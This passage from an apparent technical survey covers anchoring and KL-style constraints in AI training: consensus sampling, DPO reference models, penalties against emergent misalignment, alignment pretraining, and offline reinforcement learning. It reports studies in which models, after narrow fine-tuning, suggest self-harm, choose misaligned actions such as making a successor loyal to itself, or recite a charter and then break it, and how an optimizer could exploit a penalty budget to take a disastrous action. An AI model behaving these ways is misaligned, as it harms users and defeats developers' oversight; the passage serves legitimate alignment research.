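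Later work made the sampling part of the idea practical. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) combines k models, assuming that at least s of them are safe but not knowing which. The algorithm picks a model at random and draws an answer from it. It accepts the answer with probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average of all k. After R rejections it abstains. When s = 1, accepted answers are distributed in proportion to the lowest probability any model gives them, as in the pessimistic imitator, except that the rule applies to whole answers.

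In any one round, the chance of returning a given answer equals the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it. Over R rounds, the risk of a harmful answer is therefore at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. Kalai and colleagues tested this on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Their algorithm never returned such a picture, whereas picking a source at random would do so a third of the time. The algorithm abstained on 37% of prompts at R = 1 and on none at R = 4.

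The two honest sources in that test were copies of the same image model, so they agreed as much as two sources can. Separately trained language models may agree very little on long answers. If their distributions overlap by only one part in ten thousand, the algorithm may need on the order of ten thousand rounds to answer reliably, and its risk bound rises by the same factor. Kalai and colleagues expect better results for short or tightly specified outputs. Their experiment didn't use reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how well the method would work against an agent searching for weaknesses.

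Another weakness of an ensemble is that taking the minimum over its members removes an error only if at least one member doesn't make it. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) divides a model's avoidable prediction error into a part that disagreement within an ensemble can reveal and a part that stays hidden because the members share it. Both parts shrink as models grow, but the hidden part shrinks faster. In a family of models trained on the Dolma dataset, the paper's fitted curves imply that a model with ten times as many parameters has about 30% less visible error and 45% less hidden error. As models grow, ensembles should therefore reveal a larger share of their members' avoidable error.

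Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that ensemble members disagree much less if they share most of their training and separate only near the end. An ensemble built this way takes the least compute to train, but it would be a poor substitute for a broad set of plausible models.

These measurements concern average error in predicting text, which an action with a probability of one in a million hardly affects. Suppose every member of an ensemble assigns that probability to a disastrous action the trusted person would never take. The minimum across the members is then still one in a million, and there is no disagreement to make the imitator ask for help. With a budget of 13.8 nats, an optimizer could take the action every time.

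## Should a language model be anchored to its pretrained or its fine-tuned version?

Developers usually anchor a language model to a saved copy of itself from earlier in training, either the pretrained or the fine-tuned version. Few have a model that imitates trusted people to use instead.

A pretrained model can continue a text in the voice of almost anyone who writes. Suppose that, when asked about the two medicines, it writes as a swindler selling a fake remedy in 1 answer out of 100 and recommends seeing a doctor in 5 out of 100. Fine-tuning on good examples might reduce the swindler to 1 answer in 10,000. If the people who wrote the examples seldom recommended seeing a doctor, it might also reduce that advice to 1 answer in 1,000. A policy that always plays the swindler is then 4.6 nats from the pretrained anchor and 9.2 from the fine-tuned one. A policy that always recommends seeing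 a doctor is 3.0 nats from the pretrained anchor and 6.9 from the fine-tuned one. Anchoring to the fine-tuned model therefore increases the penalty for both policies, because the penalty depends on how rare their answers are under the anchor, not on whether they are good.

A policy anchored to the pretrained model also incurs little penalty for continuing to write as a swindler. As with the silent teacher in the previous section, most of the penalty comes from switching into the character, because once a text opens in a swindler's voice, the pretrained model gives high probability to more of the same. Anchoring to a fine-tuned model helps only if fine-tuning has taught that model to drop a bad character partway through, which ordinary example answers rarely show.

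### What developers use

Ziegler and colleagues anchored to the pretrained model, but the InstructGPT team anchored to a fine-tuned one, and that became the norm. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, call it the de facto standard and list Anthropic's Claude among the systems trained this way. They also describe a newer practice of anchoring to a distilled model, a small model trained to imitate a larger one. Developers do this because a distilled model costs less to align, they often want a small model in the end, and capable distilled models are easy to obtain. Cha and Cho complain that researchers have written much about how to penalize distance from the anchor but very little about which model the anchor should be.

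Anchoring to the fine-tuned model is the norm for two good reasons, though neither shows that the model is safe. Reinforcement learning normally starts from the fine-tuned model, so the penalty for moving away from the anchor begins at zero, and the reward model is usually more reliable near it.

### Changing the reference in direct preference optimization

Most experiments that vary the anchor use direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model without a separate reward model, using pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. It rearranges the formula for the optimal KL-penalized policy to give the reward, so an answer's implied reward is β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)), plus a constant that cancels within each pair. Training adjusts π to give the better answer in each pair the higher implied reward.

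The implied reward measures change relative to the anchor, so a trained model can keep the anchor's mistakes. Suppose the anchor gives the worse of two answers 1,000 times as often as the better one, and training reduces this to ten times. The better answer now has the higher implied reward, but the model still usually gives the worse one.

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) reports this pattern in a fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. The data contained 64,000 pairs of answers scored by GPT-4. Before DPO, the model gave the better answer the higher probability in only 43.5% of the validation pairs, which is worse than guessing. (Length may explain part of this, since longer answers have lower total probability and GPT-4 may have preferred them.) After DPO at β = 0.1, the implied reward was higher for the better answer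 in 71.8% of pairs, but the model's own probability was higher in only 49.5%. Lowering β to 0.005 raised the figure for the model's own probability to 70.4%.

But weakening the anchor that far made the model worse at following instructions. Liu and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 804 instructions with answers that GPT-4 wrote. The Mistral model's score, adjusted for answer length, rose from 7.6 before DPO to 14.0 at β = 0.1 and 16.3 at β = 0.01, then fell to 12.4 at β = 0.005. A second model, Tulu 2, peaked at β = 0.02 and broke down completely at 0.005. Two well-known open recipes had used 0.1 for the same models, so their anchors were probably tighter than necessary for this benchmark. But the best setting was close to the point of failure. At low β, the training made a few tokens thousands of times less likely on average. Among the common tokens,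 the marker that ends an answer was affected most, and the answers grew longer.

Liu and colleagues next replaced the anchor with a stronger model but still trained the original one. The table gives the best score across the values of β.

| Anchor | Anchor's own score | Mistral after DPO | Tulu 2 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own fine-tuned version | 7.6 (Mistral), 8.5 (Tulu 2) | 16.3 | 10.5 |
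| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.6 | 20.3 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4 | 15.4 | 11.2 |

They conclude that a stronger anchor helps only if it is compatible with the model in training, probably through a shared architecture or shared pretraining data. Mistral did best with an anchor built on the same base model, and Tulu 2, which descends from Llama 2, did best with Llama 3. Four pairings are limited evidence for this conclusion. Tulu 2's gain was 0.7 points, while the sampling error with 804 instructions could be about one point.

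Mistral's gain is large enough to take seriously, but the trained model only matched its new anchor. The best β with that anchor was 1, compared with 0.01 when the anchor was the model's own fine-tuned version. At β = 1, DPO nearly stops adjusting the policy on a pair once its log-odds for the better answer exceed the anchor's by about three nats, whereas at β = 0.01 the gap must reach about 300. Much of the training with the stronger anchor therefore probably consisted of copying that anchor's preferences. A developer who uses a stronger model as the anchor should expect the trained model to copy its faults too.

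Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, get a better anchor without borrowing one. They train a model once, use the result as the anchor, and then train the original fine-tuned model again on the same pairs. They explain the benefit by the weight that DPO gives each pair:

λ = σ(β·log(π₀(y⁺)/π₀(y⁻)) − β·log(π(y⁺)/π(y⁻)))

Here y⁺ is the better answer, y⁻ is the worse one, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. In ordinary DPO, the policy starts as a copy of the anchor, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. With the new anchor, the weights differ between pairs from the first step. At β = 0.05, a pair starts with a weight of 0.73 if the first round raised the log-odds of the better answer by 20 nats, and 0.27 if it lowered them by 20 nats.

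Across Llama and Qwen models with three to seven billion parameters, this "guiding" anchor raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by an average of 2.5 points. The gain doesn't seem to come from extra computation, since on one Llama model ordinary DPO scored 36.3 after one pass through the data and 35.2 after two, while the guided version scored 39.3. When Pan and colleagues split the pairs in half, an anchor trained on the same half as the policy worked better than one trained on the other half, though for one of the halves neither anchor made much difference.

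The guiding anchor gives up much of the protection that an anchor is for. If both rounds reached their optimum, the final policy would be

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β₁ + r(y)/β₂)

where π₀ is the original fine-tuned model and β₁ and β₂ are the coefficients of the two rounds. This is what one round of training would give at a lower β. The Llama model used 0.05 in both rounds, which is equivalent to 0.025. The weighting also favors whatever the first round learned. If the raters liked invented citations and the first round picked this up, the second round gives more weight to the pairs that reward them. Pan and colleagues are open about the change, describing the anchor's role as shifting from a constraint to a guide. Neither their benchmarks nor those of Liu and colleagues measure whether the result is safe.

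### When the anchor is too narrow

Cha and Cho focus on the good answers that an anchor lacks. Distillation keeps a large model's common behaviors but drops many of its rare ones. If the designers want one of the rare ones, a policy anchored to the distilled model seldom samples it, so training has little to reinforce. When the policy does produce it, the penalty for departing from the anchor is high. Cha and Cho recommend aligning the large model before distilling it.

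The first experiment used points in a plane. The true distribution had eight clusters, a broad model covered six of them, and a distilled model covered either four or three. The reward was highest at the center of one chosen cluster. Over 20 runs per setting, aligning the broad model before distilling it gave higher and more consistent rewards than distilling it first, with both DPO and reinforcement learning. More training didn't close the gap. Before any alignment, the broad model produced more than twice as many samples near the maximum reward as the three-cluster model.

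Cha and Cho's language model test used the small SmolLM2 family. They trained a model with 360 million parameters on text sampled from a larger one, then distilled it into a model with 135 million. As before, aligning before distilling earned more reward, over three runs. This supports their advice about the order of the steps better than their explanation, because the broad anchor was also a larger network and the policy in training changed along with the anchor. Either difference could have produced the result. The reward also favored text that was likely under a third model, which Cha and Cho had built to concentrate on common text, so the experiment didn't test whether a narrow anchor blocks behavior that is rare and desirable.

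Their account of the penalty also depends on extreme cases. They argue that if the anchor rarely gives the better answer, DPO gives that pair almost no weight. But when the policy starts as a copy of the anchor, the weight starts at 0.5 however wrong the anchor is. Suppose the anchor gives the worse answer a million times as often as the better one. By the time the policy gives the two equally often, the weight has fallen to 0.20 at β = 0.1 and only to 0.47 at β = 0.01. At β = 1 it would be one in a million, and the problem they describe would be real. At the low values that worked best for Liu and colleagues, the shortage of samples is probably the larger obstacle. Developers can reduce that shortage by writing examples of the missing behavior and fine-tuning on them before they freeze the anchor.

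### An aligned model as the anchor for later training

Companies often train a finished chatbot further, or let customers do so. This can cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes the model behave badly on unrelated topics. In one case, a model trained to write code with hidden security holes suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday question.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether an anchor prevents this. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen chatbot on subtly harmful examples from four fields, with a KL penalty toward the original chatbot computed on the same examples. They compared this with another defense, mixing in 5% ordinary, harmless examples. They chose harmless examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability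 than the aligned model did, and excluded refusals. They then used another model to grade the fine-tuned models' answers to general questions and to questions from the training field.

| Training examples | General questions, no defense | KL penalty | Mixed examples | Same field, no defense | KL penalty | Mixed examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 52% | 26% | 53% |
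| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 23% | 9% | 22% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 52% | 36% | 52% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 17% | 7% | 18% |

The figures are shares of misaligned answers. The penalty prevented more than nine-tenths of the spread, though it didn't restore the original chatbot's rate of 0.08%. It also cut the trained behavior by between a third and almost two-thirds. Few customers want harmful legal advice, but the penalty would also weaken any legitimate behavior that the original chatbot seldom shows. The mixed examples limited the spread at least as well and left the trained behavior intact. Most of these figures come from single runs.

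On harmless tasks, the penalty's effect on learning varied widely. Kaczér and colleagues invented an algebra task in which the symbols for operations such as addition and subtraction exchange meanings. On the versions with exchanged symbols, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while fine-tuning with the penalty stayed at 0% to 1%. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, which the original chatbot also answered with 0% accuracy. Accuracy there reached 45% with the penalty and 42% without it. The reason may be that the original chatbot strongly predicted the usual meaning of a plus sign, and so gave the new answers almost no probability, whereas its predictions in Faroese were merely uncertain. In a reinforcement learning test on school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty and to 88% with one.

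A developer can avoid some of this drawback by applying the penalty to other prompts. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) trained a Qwen model on bad medical advice and computed the KL penalty on about 300 separate examples of good behavior. This gave a better trade-off than mixing the same examples into the training data or using several more elaborate methods. That seems to contradict the table, but the examples differed. The paper's examples came from a dataset of comparisons, where the preferred answer is sometimes only the less bad of two. Training on such an answer teaches the model its flaws, whereas the KL penalty uses the answer only as context and keeps the model close to what the original model would have said next.

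The penalty mainly protects the topics it covers. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues taught a small model to find greatest common divisors, using conversations in which every answer that a user proposed was correct. The model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. Examples of correcting people about divisors stopped it from agreeing with wrong divisors, but examples about capital cities didn't. A developer therefore has to guess where bad behavior might spread before choosing the prompts.

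A narrower approach constrains only the parts of the network linked to misbehavior. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) compares selected internal features of the model in training with those of a frozen copy, and applies a penalty only when one moves in the harmful direction. Misalignment can still return if training goes on long enough. The effects of an ordinary KL penalty may not last either. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding that a little further training without the penalty is enough for misalignment to spread.

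Emergent misalignment may also be less common than these experiments suggest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both of them large. The models usually learned the intended task before they began to misbehave. Stopping training early, with no anchor in the objective, therefore avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that one result, an almost immediate recovery after a few good examples, was largely due to differences in the length of the training answers.

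When developers train a chatbot further after alignment, the better anchor is the last version they tested and accepted before adding the new data. The pretrained model would pull the chatbot back toward the behavior they had worked to remove.

### Changing what the anchor contains

Developers can also improve the anchor by changing its pretraining data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios, such as whether to make a successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on two sets of questions, before any post-training. The researchers had generated training documents to match the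 first set but not the second.

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Texts about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Texts about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, although the added texts made up only about 1% of the data and the filter removed over 9% of it. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because the filtered data had no examples of an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, which many of the added texts described. They still think filtering is useful for keeping a model from learning about a dangerous subject. They also mention earlier projects that built human preferences into pretraining. For example, a developer could label each passage with a quality score and later ask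 the model only for text with a high score.

The benefit of the added texts remained after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the added texts. Adding the texts only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well. Average scores on seven ability tests fell by two to four percentage points, and the method didn't prevent emergent misalignment. It is hard to explain why, after post-training, the model trained on extra texts about misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text.

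Even this improvement gives only modest protection during reinforcement learning. If the anchor model would take the misaligned action 34% of the time in some situation, a policy that always takes it is 1.1 nats away. At 9%, the distance is 2.4 nats. At β = 0.1, the better anchor therefore adds only 0.13 points to the penalty, which a small flaw in the reward could outweigh. The scenarios also offered two written options, so they show which action a model picks when given the alternatives, but give little evidence of how often it would think of the bad one by itself.

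Later experiments have had mixed results on how long such effects last. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models between pretraining and fine-tuning on documents discussing a developer's rules for its AI. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on the documents. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), similar documents improved behavior on tests unlike the training tasks, and the effect could persist through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found that the effects tended to disappear when models were trained to reason, with no clear gains on realistic tests.

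*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small amount of fine-tuning data can largely undo the effect of earlier training. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by a charter of fairness rules or by the lowest price. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions for which the charter and the price selected the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the decisions (2%) replaced by ones that favored the lower price over the charter, that figure fell to 13%.

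Reinforcement learning weakened the effect of the charter documents even without conflicting examples. In a smaller model that answered without reasoning first, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning. Versions that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew.

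Most of these results come from one run per setting in an artificial world, and AI companies may have better methods. The results still bear on how a developer should vet an anchor. In conversation, the model that followed the charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time gave similarly accurate accounts of its rules and expressed similar support for them. The difference between them showed up only in decisions where following the charter cost money.

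## What do behavior-cloning constraints in offline reinforcement learning allow?

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has to find a good policy from a fixed dataset, such as a hospital's treatment records or a robot's logs. It can't try a new action and see how it scores, as a language model can with a new answer in online reinforcement learning. The usual anchor is the policy that collected the data, called the behavior policy. Developers choose it because its actions are the only ones whose results they know, not because it behaved well.

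### Why unfamiliar actions look good

Suppose a hospital's doctors gave a drug in doses of 5 to 10 milligrams, and patients did better at the higher end. A network fitted to these records may wrongly predict that 50 milligrams would work even better. An offline learner keeps this mistake because it can't try the dose in a simulator, see the bad result and correct its estimate.

The mistake also spreads. Most offline methods learn a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Each record contains a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. Training moves Q(s, a) toward

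r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)

The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The target includes the network's own estimate for the next state (bootstrapping), and the maximum runs over every action a′, including those missing from the data. If the network overrates one of these missing actions, the maximum can select it, and the network then learns to overrate the recorded action that led to s′ as well. The next round of training passes the error back another step. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, show that the error after each round is at most the new fitting error plus γ times the largest expected error one step later. If the fitting error is the same in every round, the total can reach 1/(1 − γ) times that error, or 100 times at γ = 0.99.

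In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) isolated the problem by training two agents with the same algorithm on the same data at the same time. One agent controlled Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and its experience formed the dataset. The other learned only from that dataset, and it did much worse in every trial. When the dataset was instead a million steps from an expert, the offline agent soon preferred actions that the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged.

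More data didn't help in Kumar and colleagues' tests on another simulated robot. An unconstrained agent trained on an expert's records earned negative returns while predicting very large positive ones. Unconstrained learning often did well on records of random behavior, because they left no action unfamiliar. An unconstrained learner can therefore do worse with an expert's records than with a beginner's, because the expert's contain so few mistakes to learn from.

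### Staying near the data

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy is batch-constrained Q-learning, or BCQ. It trains a generative model G to propose actions like those in the data. In each state, the policy draws n proposals, lets another network adjust each one by at most Φ, and takes the one with the highest estimated value:

π(s) = argmax Q(s, aᵢ + ξᵢ), where aᵢ is drawn from G(s) and |ξᵢ| ≤ Φ

With n = 1 and Φ = 0, BCQ is behavior cloning, which is supervised training to copy the recorded actions. As n and Φ grow, it approaches ordinary Q-learning. If Φ is zero, BCQ is best-of-n sampling with Q as the reward model, so in any one state no action can become more than n times as likely as it is under G. The adjustments allowed by a nonzero Φ weaken this cap, because a slightly altered action may be one that nobody took.

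Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in environments without randomness, a learner restricted to recorded actions does at least as well as the behavior policy from any recorded state. BCQ only approximates that restriction, but in one test it far outperformed its demonstrator, an expert policy that took random actions 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions.

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a penalty instead. Their framework, BRAC, defines a policy's value as

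V(s) = E[Σ γᵗ·(rₜ − β·D(π, π₀))]

where π₀ is the behavior policy and D is a divergence, such as KL, measured in each state the policy visits. Developers can include the penalty in the value estimates, as here, or apply it only when updating the policy. Including it lets the learner foresee that an action leads somewhere it will have to depart from the data. Penalizing only the update ignores those later costs, like the training code described earlier that penalizes each token for its own divergence alone. *BRAC+* (2021) also shows that value estimates can still diverge when only the policy update carries a penalty.

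The behavior policy's probabilities are usually unknown, so BRAC often needs a cloned copy of that policy to calculate the divergence D. The learned policy is then anchored to the copy, including its imitation errors.

The simplest method is TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu proposed in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They took TD3, an existing algorithm that trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate, and changed only the policy update. The new update maximizes

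E[λ·Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²]

over the recorded states and actions. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this as BRAC with squared error as the divergence, applied to the policy update alone.

A squared-error penalty effectively anchors the policy to the average recorded action in each state, since the average of (π(s) − a)² over the recorded actions a equals the squared distance from π(s) to their mean, plus a constant. That average may be an action nobody took. If half the drivers in a dataset pass a tree on the left and half on the right, the penalty pulls the policy toward the tree. A divergence between probabilities doesn't have this weakness. How far the policy departs from the mean also depends on the value estimates. If estimated value rises by g per unit of movement, the policy settles λg/2 from the mean, where λ is the weight on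 estimated value, so overestimating g tenfold moves the policy ten times too far.

Kumar, Zhou, Tucker and Levine proposed conservative Q-learning (CQL) in 2020. It lowers the value estimates of unfamiliar actions by adding a penalty to the training of Q:

β·(log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Σ π₀(a|s)·Q(s, a))

The first term is large when any action has a high value, and the second is the average value of the recorded actions. The penalty therefore falls on values that stand out above those in the data. To see by how much, suppose a table stores a separate value for each action, let y(a) be the value that the records support, and weight the squared fitting error by one half. Setting the derivative to zero gives

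Q(a) = y(a) − β·(p(a)/π₀(a) − 1)

where p is the policy that chooses actions in proportion to exp Q. If p takes an action 20 times as often as the behavior policy does, that action's value drops by 19β. The average reduction under p is β times the chi-squared divergence from p to the anchor. Nothing in the records supports the value of an action that never occurs, so training keeps lowering it. Networks follow this less exactly, because changing the value of one action also changes others.

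These papers all reported strong benchmark scores, most of which are now only of historical interest. In June 2021, TD3+BC matched the leading methods with its one change. Four months later, *BRAC+* claimed improvements of 40% to 87% over earlier methods with behavior penalties and 6% over the best method of any kind. TD3+BC's reputation has lasted better than most. *Expert or not?* (2025) says it has "performed admirably" across many tasks, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, presents it as a simple, strong baseline. But a high score on these benchmarks doesn't necessarily mean a method makes good use of the reward, as the wrong-reward experiments below show.

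### Matching the data or staying within its support

Suppose the best action in some state appears in 5% of the records. A policy within 0.1 nats of the behavior policy can take it at most about 17% of the time. A support constraint, which rules out only unrecorded actions, lets the policy take it every time. The difference matters most when the data come from a poor policy. If the behavior policy chose uniformly among ten actions, a policy limited to 0.1 nats could choose the best one at most 26% of the time, even with enough records to identify it with certainty.

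Kumar and colleagues built an algorithm called BEAR around this distinction. In theory, it allows every policy in the set

Π_ε = {π : π(a|s) = 0 wherever π₀(a|s) < ε}

so the policy can choose freely among actions that the behavior policy takes with probability at least ε. Raising ε keeps the learner closer to well-recorded situations, where its estimates are more accurate, but makes it more likely that the set excludes the best policy. In the example, any ε above 0.05 rules out the best action. Kumar and colleagues prove a bound on the final error that contains both effects. The bound multiplies them by γ/(1 − γ)² or a similar factor, which can be nearly 10,000 at γ = 0.99, so it explains the tradeoff better than it predicts actual errors.

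BEAR can't apply this constraint directly, because it doesn't know π₀. It compares a few of the policy's actions, x, with a few recorded ones, y, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) − 2·mean k(x, y) + mean k(y, y′)

Here k scores how similar two actions are. With many samples, MMD measures the difference between whole distributions. In simulations with few samples, Kumar and colleagues found that MMD could hardly distinguish the data from a uniform distribution over the same support, so they used it as a rough test of support. BEAR worked best with four or five samples. When they replaced MMD with KL, the agent did well on an expert's data but worse on data from a half-trained policy, even after they tuned the KL version by hand.

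That comparison is weaker evidence for support constraints than it seems. Wu and colleagues reimplemented BEAR and found that the weight on its constraint rose throughout training, which implies that the policy almost never satisfied the constraint and that BEAR was in effect applying a strong MMD penalty. A fixed penalty was simpler and worked slightly better. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that the case for treating MMD as a support constraint is largely empirical, and reports that BEAR was numerically unstable on some narrow datasets.

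A support constraint's main drawback for safety is the same freedom that makes it useful. If the action in 5% of the records is harmful and the learner overrates it, the policy may take it every time, whereas the KL limit would still hold it to at most 17% of the time. The learner could plausibly make this mistake because rare actions have few records. In a state that occurs 20 times in the dataset, the 5% action appears about once, and one lucky outcome can make it look like the best choice. A support constraint therefore suits data that cover each permitted action well, and a limit on divergence gives some protection when coverage is poor.

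### Sensible policies from wrong rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested how much of an offline policy's good behavior comes from the reward. They replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers, or the true reward with its sign flipped. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms.

On Hopper, where the task is to move forward quickly without falling, the policies that the algorithm ATAC learned from these wrong rewards were often better than both the behavior policy and a clone of it. Some outperformed the policies trained on the true reward. They also kept the robot upright for longer, although none of the wrong rewards favored staying upright.

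This happens because recording stops when the robot falls, so the dataset contains nothing about what happens afterwards. ATAC is pessimistic: it assumes the worst about anything the data don't cover. The robot can therefore stay within the data for a long time only by not falling. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximizes whatever reward it is given, among policies that never leave the data's support. If all of those policies are good, the learned policy will be good almost regardless of the reward.

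Unlike a pessimistic learner, a clone doesn't plan ahead to stay within the data. It may copy an action from a recorded run that was about to end in a fall, and so end up in a state the data don't contain. This is why pessimistic learners could outperform the behavior they learned from, even without a useful reward.

For the wrong-reward runs on Hopper and a two-legged robot called Walker2d, Li and colleagues removed the records that marked a fall as the end of an episode. If they had kept these records, an agent with a negated reward might have learned to fall immediately, because ending the episode would also end its losses.

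The effect disappeared when the data didn't favor good behavior. Every HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, however badly the robot runs, so staying within the data requires no skill. Agents trained with wrong rewards on that task mostly did no better than policies trained by behavior cloning. The effect was also weaker when a mixture of policies had collected the data, since an agent could then stay within the data in many ways. Li and colleagues conclude that more varied data can make offline learning worse when the reward is unreliable, contrary to the usual advice to collect as much variety as possible. The results also depended on the algorithm, and CQL failed almost completely with wrong rewards on every Walker2d dataset.

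In the successful runs, then, the data and the constraint did nearly all the work. A developer who sees an offline agent behave well can't conclude that its reward is right. Li and colleagues suggest retraining with wrong rewards as a check, and they turn the result into a score:

bias = J*/(J* − J_wrong)

J* is the estimated best return, and J_wrong is the lowest true return among the three wrong-reward policies. If the best return is 100 and the worst of these policies earns 80, the score is 5. If that policy earns 0, the score is 1, and good behavior on that dataset depends on the reward.

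Developers can also use the effect deliberately. On a set of simulated safety tasks, Li and colleagues deleted every record of a step that incurred a safety cost and ran two ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The algorithms performed about as well as the best specialized safety methods and kept safety costs low on most tasks. The results, which the researchers call preliminary, suggest that deleting a behavior from the data can work better as a safeguard when the learner is pessimistic than when it only imitates.

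The same mechanism can also produce behavior the designers don't want. Suppose hospital records stop when a patient recovers and goes home, without marking discharge as a success. The longest records then belong to the patients who stayed ill. A pessimistic learner would avoid anything that comes after a record ends, so it might keep patients in the hospital. Li and colleagues warn that when the data are biased against what the user wants, even a correct reward may not produce the right behavior.

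### An overconfident clone

An anchor can also fail by giving too narrow a range of actions in situations missing from its training data. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied agents that train by interacting with a simulator while a KL penalty keeps them near a clone of an expert. The clone is a network that outputs a bell curve over actions in each state, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. Near the demonstrations, σ₀ reflects how much the expert's actions varied. Away from them, σ₀ should grow because the clone has no data there, but Rudner and colleagues found that it shrank almost to zero.

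If the trained policy has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its divergence from the clone is

KL = log(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/(2σ₀²) − ½

If the two means differ by 0.5 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the divergence is 0.5 nats. If σ₀ then falls to 0.005, the divergence rises to about 10,000 nats. The pull on each action toward the clone's mean grows with 1/σ₀², so it becomes 10,000 times as strong. The penalty is therefore most severe in the states where the clone's mean is little more than a guess. In Rudner and colleagues' experiments, this penalty made training slow and unstable and led the agents to learn worse policies.

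Setting a minimum for σ₀ prevents the explosion but still pulls the policy toward bad guesses. Rudner and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty increases with distance from its data. Agents with this anchor clearly outperformed the leading methods on walking and simulated robotic hand tasks.

This solution suits a learner that can explore. The penalty is weak where the anchor is uncertain, so the agent can try almost anything there and learn from the outcome. An offline learner can't correct its mistakes this way, and neither can an agent whose first mistake would be a disaster. For them, an anchor that becomes permissive in unfamiliar states stops constraining the agent where the value estimates are worst. An anchor that asks a person for help in those states, like the pessimistic imitator described earlier, avoids both problems but has to ask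 often.

A cloned anchor can work well if its confidence reflects the amount of evidence. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that a KL penalty toward a clone of a nearly optimal expert makes learning efficient. In its bound, doubling the number of demonstrations halves the interaction the learner needs. For environments with finitely many states, the clone's probabilities are

π₀(a|s) = (N(s, a) + 1)/(N(s) + A)

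where N counts demonstrations and A is the number of possible actions. If the expert took the same one of four actions on all eight visits to a state, the clone takes it 75% of the time. In a state that the expert never visited, it gives each action 25%. This clone can't become overconfident in unfamiliar states, so the proof doesn't conflict with what Rudner and colleagues observed.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

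Training a language model on a fixed set of human comparisons is also an offline problem. The anchor policy generated the answers people compared, so the reward model is accurate for answers the anchor often gives but may be badly wrong about others. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is the wrong measure of how far such a reward model can be trusted.

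Let e(y) be the reward model's error on answer y, and ρ(y) the density ratio π(y)/π₀(y). The core of their argument is a standard inequality:

E_π|e| = E_π₀[ρ·|e|] ≤ √(E_π₀[ρ²]·E_π₀[e²]) = √(C·ε²)

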